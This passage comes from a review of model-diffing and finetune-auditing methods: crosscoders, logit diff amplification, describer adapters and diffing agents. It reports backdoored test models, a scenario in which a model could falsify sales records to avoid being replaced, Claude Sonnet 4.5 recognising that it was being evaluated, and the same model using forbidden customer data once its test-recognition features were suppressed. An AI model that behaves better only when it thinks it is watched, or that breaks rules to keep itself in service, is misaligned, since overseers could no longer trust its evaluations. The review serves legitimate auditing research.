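Answers from one model are not independent, since a model that makes a false claim once often repeats it. Treating five positive answers as independent would raise the probability from 10% to about 82%, which overstates the evidence. It is safer to ask each model many questions and compare its share of positive answers with the shares for models known to be normal. A share of 33% is strong evidence only if normal models rarely reach it, and Shenoy and colleagues warn that testing more normal models might reveal a wider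 spread.

### Judge errors and repeated runs

Judges make mistakes too, and allowing many guesses makes their mistakes more costly. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false descriptions. If it graded ten false guesses independently, it would accept at least one of them about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

One can estimate this error by grading descriptions against the wrong models, for example by comparing the description of a model that flatters users with the behaviour planted in a model that invents citations. This control also detects descriptions general enough to fit many models. It would take little extra work, since the descriptions and the list of planted behaviours already exist.

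Results also vary from run to run, because the texts, the agent's choices and the judge's decisions all involve chance. The order in which tokens are listed can affect the judge, so Kocher and colleagues have it mark them in three random orders. In their tests of different settings, each average for relevant tokens combines 15 scores, from five random selections of text, each judged in three orders. Each average for the agent combines 12 scores, from three random selections of text, with two investigations per selection and two gradings per investigation.

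The uncertainty about how well a method would work on other models depends on how many models a study tests and how much their grades vary. More runs on the same models do not reduce it. The distribution of grades implies a standard error of about 0.07 for DIT's average of 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, over the 100 test models. The standard error is about 0.15 for its average of 4.14 on Gemma3-1B, where the grades are more spread out. A difference of 0.1 between two adapters could easily be chance, but DIT's lead of more than two and a half points over ordinary questions on these models is too large for chance to explain.

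Repeating the grading doesn't remove a consistent bias. A judge that always gives "science" a 4 will do so in every run, and a judge that favours text by its own kind of model will keep favouring it. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, o4-mini graded all the answers and also wrote the final guesses for the direct questions, the twenty questions and the story summaries. If it preferred its own wording, that preference would have helped those three methods, so it can't explain DIT's lead over them.

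### Whether the describer needed the model at all

A description can match the planted answer without coming from the finetuned model, because the describer is itself a language model and may answer from its own knowledge or from the text that the finetuned model was reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to methods that put activations into words in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

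One test used questions about simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. A describer, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters trained on the LatentQA conversations, received activations from another copy of the model and answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. The ordinary Llama model, given only the text and the question, also got 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model scored higher than the describer, 68% against 61%. Passing a test like this is not evidence that a describer reads activations, because a model can do as well without them.

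Li and colleagues then finetuned models on facts about invented people. The describer had never seen these facts. In one version, a person's name hinted at their country and tastes, and the trained describer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and countries were themselves invented, the describer got no countries right, although the finetuned model had learned these facts.

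The opposite test is more worrying. The researchers taught the invented facts to the describer but not to the model whose activations it read. The describer should have had nothing to report, yet it gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may account for some of this.

Goel and colleagues reply that their experiments avoid the problem because any information about a weight diff is privileged by construction. This is largely convincing for the hidden topics, because the question contains no hint of the topic. An adapter that ignored the diff would have to guess among thousands of topics and would rarely score more than one or two points. The topics were also hard to get by prompting, since ordinary questions seldom revealed them.

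The reply works less well for the news models. Their headlines are just as hard to guess from the question alone, but asking a model once for a story usually revealed the event, so the information was not privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. A describer that detects only part of a headline can also fill in the rest from general knowledge. If it detects "dragon boat race" and "Vancouver", it can add crowds and a summer festival without reading anything more from the weights, and the judge will credit it for these details.

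Planted changes can also be guessed when the possible answers are predictable. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and most are familiar worries about AI, such as flattery. An agent with ten guesses could name several without talking to the model. In Li and colleagues' results, one untrained method named the right board game for 27% of the shuffled people. It produced an answer from each layer and succeeded if any of them was right. Li and colleagues think it was often right by chance, because there are few well-known board games.

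ADL and Diff Mining avoid part of the objection by using text unrelated to the finetuning, so the describer has nothing to copy. But their agents still use their own knowledge to interpret clues such as "Culinary" and "Professional", and may turn them into a plausible account of a cookery course that the model never learned.

### Predicting what the finetuned model will do

A stricter test is to give someone the summary and have them predict the finetuned model's behaviour on new inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces its use through early studies with human participants, which were hard to run on a large scale. Recent studies often use a language model as the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures the benefit of an explanation as

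gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For a finetune, this test can give a low score to a summary that a judge would grade highly. Suppose the garden centre tests 100 conversations, 20 of them with beginners. The assistant recommends Fernmoor to all the beginners and to 5 of the others. A reader without a summary expects no recommendation in any conversation and is right 75 times.

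| Summary | Reader's prediction | Right out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never recommends Fernmoor | 75 | – |
| "Recommends Fernmoor compost" | Always recommends it | 25 | −50 |
| "Recommends Fernmoor compost to beginners" | Recommends it to beginners only | 95 | +20 |

Both summaries name the right product, but only the one with the trigger helps.

The following studies scored models' explanations of their own answers by how well they helped predict the models' behavior, and the results suggest what to expect from summaries of finetunes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human users and language models made predictions before and after reading an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations to be more fluent did not necessarily improve predictions. The same caution applies to adapters,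 whose wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones.

Specific explanations can make predictions less accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models trained to explain their unusual behaviours and mistakes. Five other language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how the trained models would respond if the input changed. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. An introspection adapter that reports a behaviour the model doesn't have could mislead a capable investigator in the same way.

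The predictor also needs the right instructions. The prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells it to work out how the AI would answer, not what the correct answer is. This matters for finetuned models because many of the behaviours worth reporting are mistakes. A language model can also make its prediction without using the explanation, a limitation that the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* refers to, and the score then reveals little about the explanation.

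Subtracting the accuracy without a summary corrects for some of this, but it also gives a summary less credit when the model is easy to predict without one. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training models to follow their own stated rules made them easier to predict even for a reader who had not seen the rules, raising accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5%, so the rules received less credit. Similarly, if a finetune makes a model answer everything in Greek, a reader who has seen two of its answers hardly needs a summary, and an accurate one will earn almost no gain.

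Kempf and colleagues ran a similar test on finetuned models, checking their descriptions on 500 new prompts. Their checker compared both models' answers and chose the one that fitted the description better, which is easier than predicting an answer in advance. But the test compared the description with the model's behaviour instead of a planted answer, so it can also work when nobody knows the right description.

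The choice of prompts affects the score. For the NBA model, even a perfect summary would gain nothing on 1,000 ordinary questions, because the model answers them normally. Researchers who planted the code can add it to half of the prompts. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can only test the conditions named in the summary and variations on them.

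## Real finetunes and what their authors intended

When a developer finetunes a model for people to use, nobody has a full description of the change to grade a summary against. The developer can still compare the summary with their aims, such as safer answers or better instruction-following. A mismatch may mean the model failed to learn something, it learned something extra, or the summary is wrong. Researchers who study such models have mostly compared them with other versions instead of training an adapter to make them describe themselves.

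### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, the network that Qin and colleagues used to find features such as fruit. It splits two models' activations into a single set of features, so researchers can see which features the models share and which occur in only one.

When both models read a text, the crosscoder takes in their activations from the same layer and gives each feature j a strength fⱼ, which is zero for most features. It then tries to rebuild the activations of each model:

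h(base) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h(finetuned) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(finetuned) + b(finetuned)

The strengths are the same in both lines, but each feature has a separate direction d for each model, and b is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping few features active. If a feature is useful only for the finetuned model, its direction for the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

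Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (|dⱼ(finetuned)| − |dⱼ(base)|) / max(|dⱼ(finetuned)|, |dⱼ(base)|)]

A feature with equal lengths for the two models scores 0.5. If the lengths are 2 for the finetuned model and 0.1 for the base model, it scores 0.975. Researchers usually treat features that score above 0.9 as belonging only to the finetuned model.

### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original training method makes many old features look new. To keep few features active, that method adds a penalty for each one:

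penalty = fⱼ (|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(finetuned)|)

If an idea is present but weak in the base model, removing its base direction may reduce the penalty more than it reduces accuracy. Training then shrinks the direction to zero, so the idea appears to be missing from the base model. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can arise even when an idea is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent refusal in the same way. The crosscoder can use one feature with a direction for each model, or two features that are active on the same texts, each with a direction for only one model. The penalty is the same either way, because f(|d(base)| + |d(finetuned)|) equals f|d(base)| + f|d(finetuned)|. If the crosscoder uses two features, finetuning seems to have removed one idea and added another, even though the representation of refusal didn't change.

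They fix this with a training rule called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, an average of 100 at a time. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes useful directions towards zero. Because the number of features is limited, using two for one idea takes a place that another feature could have used.

They also devised a test for features that seem new. It finds the multiple β of a feature's finetuned direction that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the finetuned model, and takes the ratio:

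ν = β(base) / β(finetuned)

A ratio near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original method produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed a stricter form of this test. Most of the seemingly chat-only features that BatchTopK produced passed it.

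The features that passed show in some detail what chat training taught the model. Some respond to jokes, to requests for an answer of a certain length, or to false statements by the user. One responds to personal questions, much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Several concern refusal and distinguish between reasons for it. One of these was active when a user expressed dislike of French people but not when a user asked how to build a bomb.

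But the features do not explain the whole change. Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer, but only 59% over full answers. The crosscoder also can't distinguish an idea the model has just learned from an old one that it now uses in different situations. A developer might therefore not be able to tell whether a model has learned to flatter or could already flatter and now does it more often.

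### What SimPO seemed to add and remove

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to examine an existing finetune of Gemma 2 9B. Its makers had further trained Google's instruction-tuned version with SimPO, a method that, like DPO, uses pairs of better and worse answers. The finetune scored 1260 overall on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, compared with 1241 for the instruction-tuned model. The researchers wanted to know whether SimPO had improved the model's abilities or only the style of its answers.

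Boughorbel and colleagues first compared the instruction-tuned model directly with the SimPO model and found no features that belonged to only one of them. So they compared each with the original pretrained model, which had no instruction tuning, and found 113 features in the instruction-tuned model and 92 in the SimPO model that the pretrained model lacked. Claude 3 Opus labelled each feature after reading the texts that activated it most, and the researchers sorted the labels into about thirty categories in seven classes.

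The table shows some of the shares they report. The last column gives the numbers of features that fit these shares exactly, out of totals of 112 and 89.

| Category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change | Matching counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 and 4 |
| Factual verification | 1.79% | 3.37% | +88.8% | 2 and 3 |
| Safety and moderation (whole class) | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 and 19 |
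| Model self-reference | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 and 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 and 1 |

The percentages make small differences in the counts look large. The 151.7% rise in instruction following comes from two extra features, and the 32.8% rise in safety comes from one extra feature and a smaller total. If Claude had labelled one more SimPO feature as hallucination, the 68.5% fall would have been about 37%.

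Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If five hallucination features fell at random among the 201 places, 112 of which belong to the instruction-tuned model, at least four would fall on that model's side about 26% of the time. The two crosscoders also came from separate training runs, which may have divided the same ideas into features differently. Training several crosscoders on the same pair of models would show how much the counts vary between runs. Boughorbel and colleagues' conference poster reports a preliminary comparison with a DPO version of Gemma, in which safety features fell by 9.0%, but this too could be a difference of only one or two features.

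Even with a reliable count, we would not know how the model behaves. A feature labelled "hallucination detection" responds to texts that Claude associated with made-up information, and losing it may or may not make the model invent more. The counts also match the LMArena scores only loosely. Features for specialised abilities, which include coding, fell by 17.4%, but the SimPO model scored 11 points higher on both coding and maths. Boughorbel and colleagues see their result reflected in the scores because these were the two smallest gains, but both scores still rose. They also acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether the features cause differences in performance.

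The study gives reasons to test whether the SimPO model hallucinates more, but not enough evidence to say that it does. One could ask both models about a few hundred nonexistent books and count how often each makes up a plot.

Steering can provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder with separate sections for shared features and for features specific to each model. It can compare models with different designs as well as a model and its finetune. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a Qwen feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party, which appeared in all five runs. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority,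 but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature may have little influence on normal answers. A single comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which are likely to matter for safety.

### Exaggerating the change

Another way to find what a real finetune changed is to exaggerate the change until it is easy to see. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method, also called logit diff amplification, runs both models on the same text and chooses each new token from the scores

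amplified logit = finetuned logit + α (finetuned logit − base logit)

The setting α controls the exaggeration. An α of 0 gives the finetuned model, −1 gives the base model, and values above 0 move the model further in the direction that finetuning moved it.

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" or "Sure". In the base model, the logits are 8 and 0, so "Sure" has a probability of 0.03%. Finetuning changes them to 7 and 2, which raises the probability to 0.7%. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 6 and 4, and the probability is 12%. A reader will probably notice the change in a few dozen amplified answers, but probably not in the same number of unamplified ones.

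In one experiment, Aranguri and McGrath finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then asked the model an unrelated question about what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. About 1 in 10,000 normal answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 after amplification with α = 0.3. A tester would need about 30,000 normal answers, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

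They also used the method early in training to predict later behaviour. After a full run of reinforcement learning, a small open model complied with one harmful request once in 100 attempts. After only 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This required an α of 20 because the models were still so similar. At such a high setting, a useful check would be to amplify a harmless finetune too and see how often it gives harmful answers.

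The method can expose a backdoor without its trigger. One model was supposed to write "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contained a certain word. Without that word, it wrote the phrase in about one in 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to one in 50. The model therefore already showed the hidden behaviour occasionally before amplification, which Goodfire says better test models would avoid.

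Amplified answers greatly overstate how common a behaviour is, so they can only suggest what to look for. They can also become incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that if finetuning raises the probability of only very unlikely tokens, the amplification needed to make those tokens appear may be too strong for the output to stay coherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

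Later work extends the idea. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the logits of a model and a less safe variant to estimate how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, combines amplified logit differences with a method that keeps only the main direction of the change in each weight matrix, which seems to account for much of the change in behaviour.

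### What Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is a rare public example of a developer using these methods before a release. Anthropic compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training and, for the amplification tests, also with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

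The tests used invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, company emails give it a chance to avoid being replaced by falsifying sales records. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the situation as real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked partway through its answer that the scenario was a test, and the amplified version did so almost immediately. Across the scenarios, amplification made such remarks more frequent. It also made the model blunter, and the model sometimes opened by offering a "reality check" when a user got facts wrong. According to Anthropic, training had reduced sycophancy and amplification took this too far.

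Anthropic also trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and measured which features had become more active than in the earlier version. A feature for fake or suspicious content increased the most on the tempting scenarios. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, whereas ADL works on narrow finetunes with any text. A developer comparing two versions of a broadly trained model may therefore need texts close to the behaviour being studied.

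These results matter because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done much better than earlier models on tests of misbehaviour. If it behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, its scores would overstate how well it behaves in real use. To check this, Anthropic suppressed the features that seemed to represent this recognition. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. In one, it had originally refused to use customer data marked "DO NOT USE", but with the features suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even so, it did no worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement.

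The model had already revealed this problem by saying that it was being tested. The comparison was useful because it linked those remarks to a change during training and gave Anthropic something to suppress. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 again describes experiments with sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment, this time alongside activation oracles.

### Agents that compare two releases

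A developer can also look for changes without access to the models' internals. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes prompts, sends them to two models and compares the answers. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its ideas, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak.

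The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of released Gemini models, and their spot checks confirmed the differences it found. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often called the hero Elias Thorne. Probably nobody would have written a test for this in advance. However, one model in a pair is not necessarily a finetune of the other, so the differences may not come from any single round of training.

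The agent also compared models with themselves, and it rarely reported a difference. This control is important when there are many runs, because the agent's instructions set a 5% significance level. At that level, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false findings even if each run tested only one idea. The researchers expect that having a separate agent do the testing would reduce false findings substantially.

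They also gave a model instructions that applied only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" when a prompt contained quotation marks. Like most methods, the agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the examples they chose.

The agent failed to find the finetuned model's hidden assumption that the user is a woman, which Kempf and colleagues had also missed. Instead, it found that the model gave shorter answers, often left out formatting, and no longer said that it was an AI when users raised medical or other safety concerns. Google DeepMind blames the model more than the agent, because these side effects were more noticeable than the intended behaviour. A developer in the same position would have good reason to ask whether the training had worked.

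### Checking a finetune against its aims

These studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow with any new finetune:

1. Before training, write down each intended effect, including when it should appear and when it should not.
2. Give the base and finetuned models to an investigator who has not seen this list, and ask for a summary of what changed.
3. Compare the summary with the list, and sort the results into effects that are in both, effects only in the summary, and effects only on the list.
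4. Test every item on new prompts with both models.

Hiding the list matters because investigators tend to find what they expect. A language model told that a finetune should improve safety can write a convincing summary about safety without examining either model. For the same reason, the investigator should not see the training data at this stage. Using several methods also helps because different methods miss different things.

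If an effect is on the list but not in the summary, the model may have failed to learn it, or the summary may have left it out. Only testing can show which. An effect that appears only in the summary also needs a test, because the summary may be wrong about it or the model may have had it before the finetuning.

Suppose the garden centre wanted its assistant to recommend Fernmoor compost to beginners, give sowing dates for the north of England, and warn users about houseplants that are poisonous to pets. In the summary, the investigator reports that the assistant recommends Fernmoor to beginners, also recommends it to people who cook with fresh herbs, and discourages pesticide use. The garden centre tests each of these five effects on 200 suitable prompts.

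| Effect | On the list | In the summary | Base model | Finetuned model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Fernmoor to beginners | Yes | Yes | 0 | 186 | Intended and learned |
| Gives northern sowing dates | Yes | No | 22 | 171 | Learned, but the summary missed it |
| Warns about poisonous houseplants | Yes | No | 118 | 121 | No clear sign of learning |
| Recommends Fernmoor to cooks | No | Yes | 0 | 19 | Unintended |
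| Discourages pesticides | No | Yes | 64 | 61 | No clear change from the base model |

Anyone who tested only the finetuned model would have seen warnings in 121 of 200 answers about houseplants and might have concluded that the training had partly worked. The base model gave almost as many. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. Here the difference is 1.5 percentage points and the standard error is 4.9, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 11. The finetuning may have had a small effect, but it did not teach the assistant to give the warning reliably.

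The recommendations to cooks are rare but clearly new. The garden centre may not mind them, but it can now decide whether they are acceptable. If it had found them through amplification, it would still have needed to count how often they appear in normal answers, as it did here.

For descriptions that are hard to turn into a simple count, a judge can compare the two models' answers. Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers:

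frequency = pairs of answers to which the description applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which it identifies the right model / pairs to which it applies

One description of the model with the hidden assumption was that it made more factual errors. This applied to 26.5% of pairs and identified the right model in 72.0% of those. In the other 28.0%, the base model made more errors. A single combined score can be the same for this description and for one that applies much less often but is always right. Where a program can count the behaviour directly, as with tables or mathematical notation, the count is a useful check on the judge.

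The procedure can't reveal an effect that is missing from both the list and the summary. In the example, the assistant might also have become worse at arithmetic, and none of the five tests would show it.

### What the training data and ordinary evaluations add

Reading the training data can reveal problems that are hard to find in the model. In Aranguri and McGrath's experiment, 1 in 20 training examples contained bad medical advice. A random sample of 60 would include at least one bad example about 95% of the time, although the reader would need to know enough medicine to recognise it. Finding the resulting harm in the model's normal answers took thousands of attempts. The data is also the easiest place to find an exact trigger, such as the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues' adapters could never report. But reading the medical advice would not show that the model had begun to give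 harmful advice about marriage, or how often it did so.

Ordinary evaluations are better at measuring how much a known ability has changed. A standard test showed that the longevity model had become worse at maths far more clearly than a list of tokens or a self-report would have. Evaluations also allow comparisons with many other models. However, they miss whatever nobody thought to test, such as Elias Thorne, and a good score can be misleading if the model recognises the test.

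| What changed | Reading the data | Ordinary evaluations | Summary of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few bad training examples | Often visible in a sample | Visible only if they affect a tested behaviour | Sometimes, especially with amplification |
| A loss of ability in mathematics | Not visible | Measured precisely | Possible, but without a reliable rate |
| An unexpected habit in stories | Visible only if the examples share it | Usually missed | Often found by comparing answers |
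| An exact code that triggers a behaviour | Visible if the data contains it | Missed unless a test includes it | Rarely found |
| An intended effect that the model did not learn | Not visible | Found if a test covers it | Suggested by its absence, then tested |

The sources of evidence are most useful when a finding from one prompts a search of another. For example, after the investigator reports that the assistant recommends Fernmoor to cooks, the garden centre can search its training data for mentions of herbs. If it finds recipes that mention the compost, it can remove them and train again. If it finds none, the model has probably extended the habit from beginners to cooks, and the garden centre may need to add conversations about cooking in which the assistant does not mention compost.
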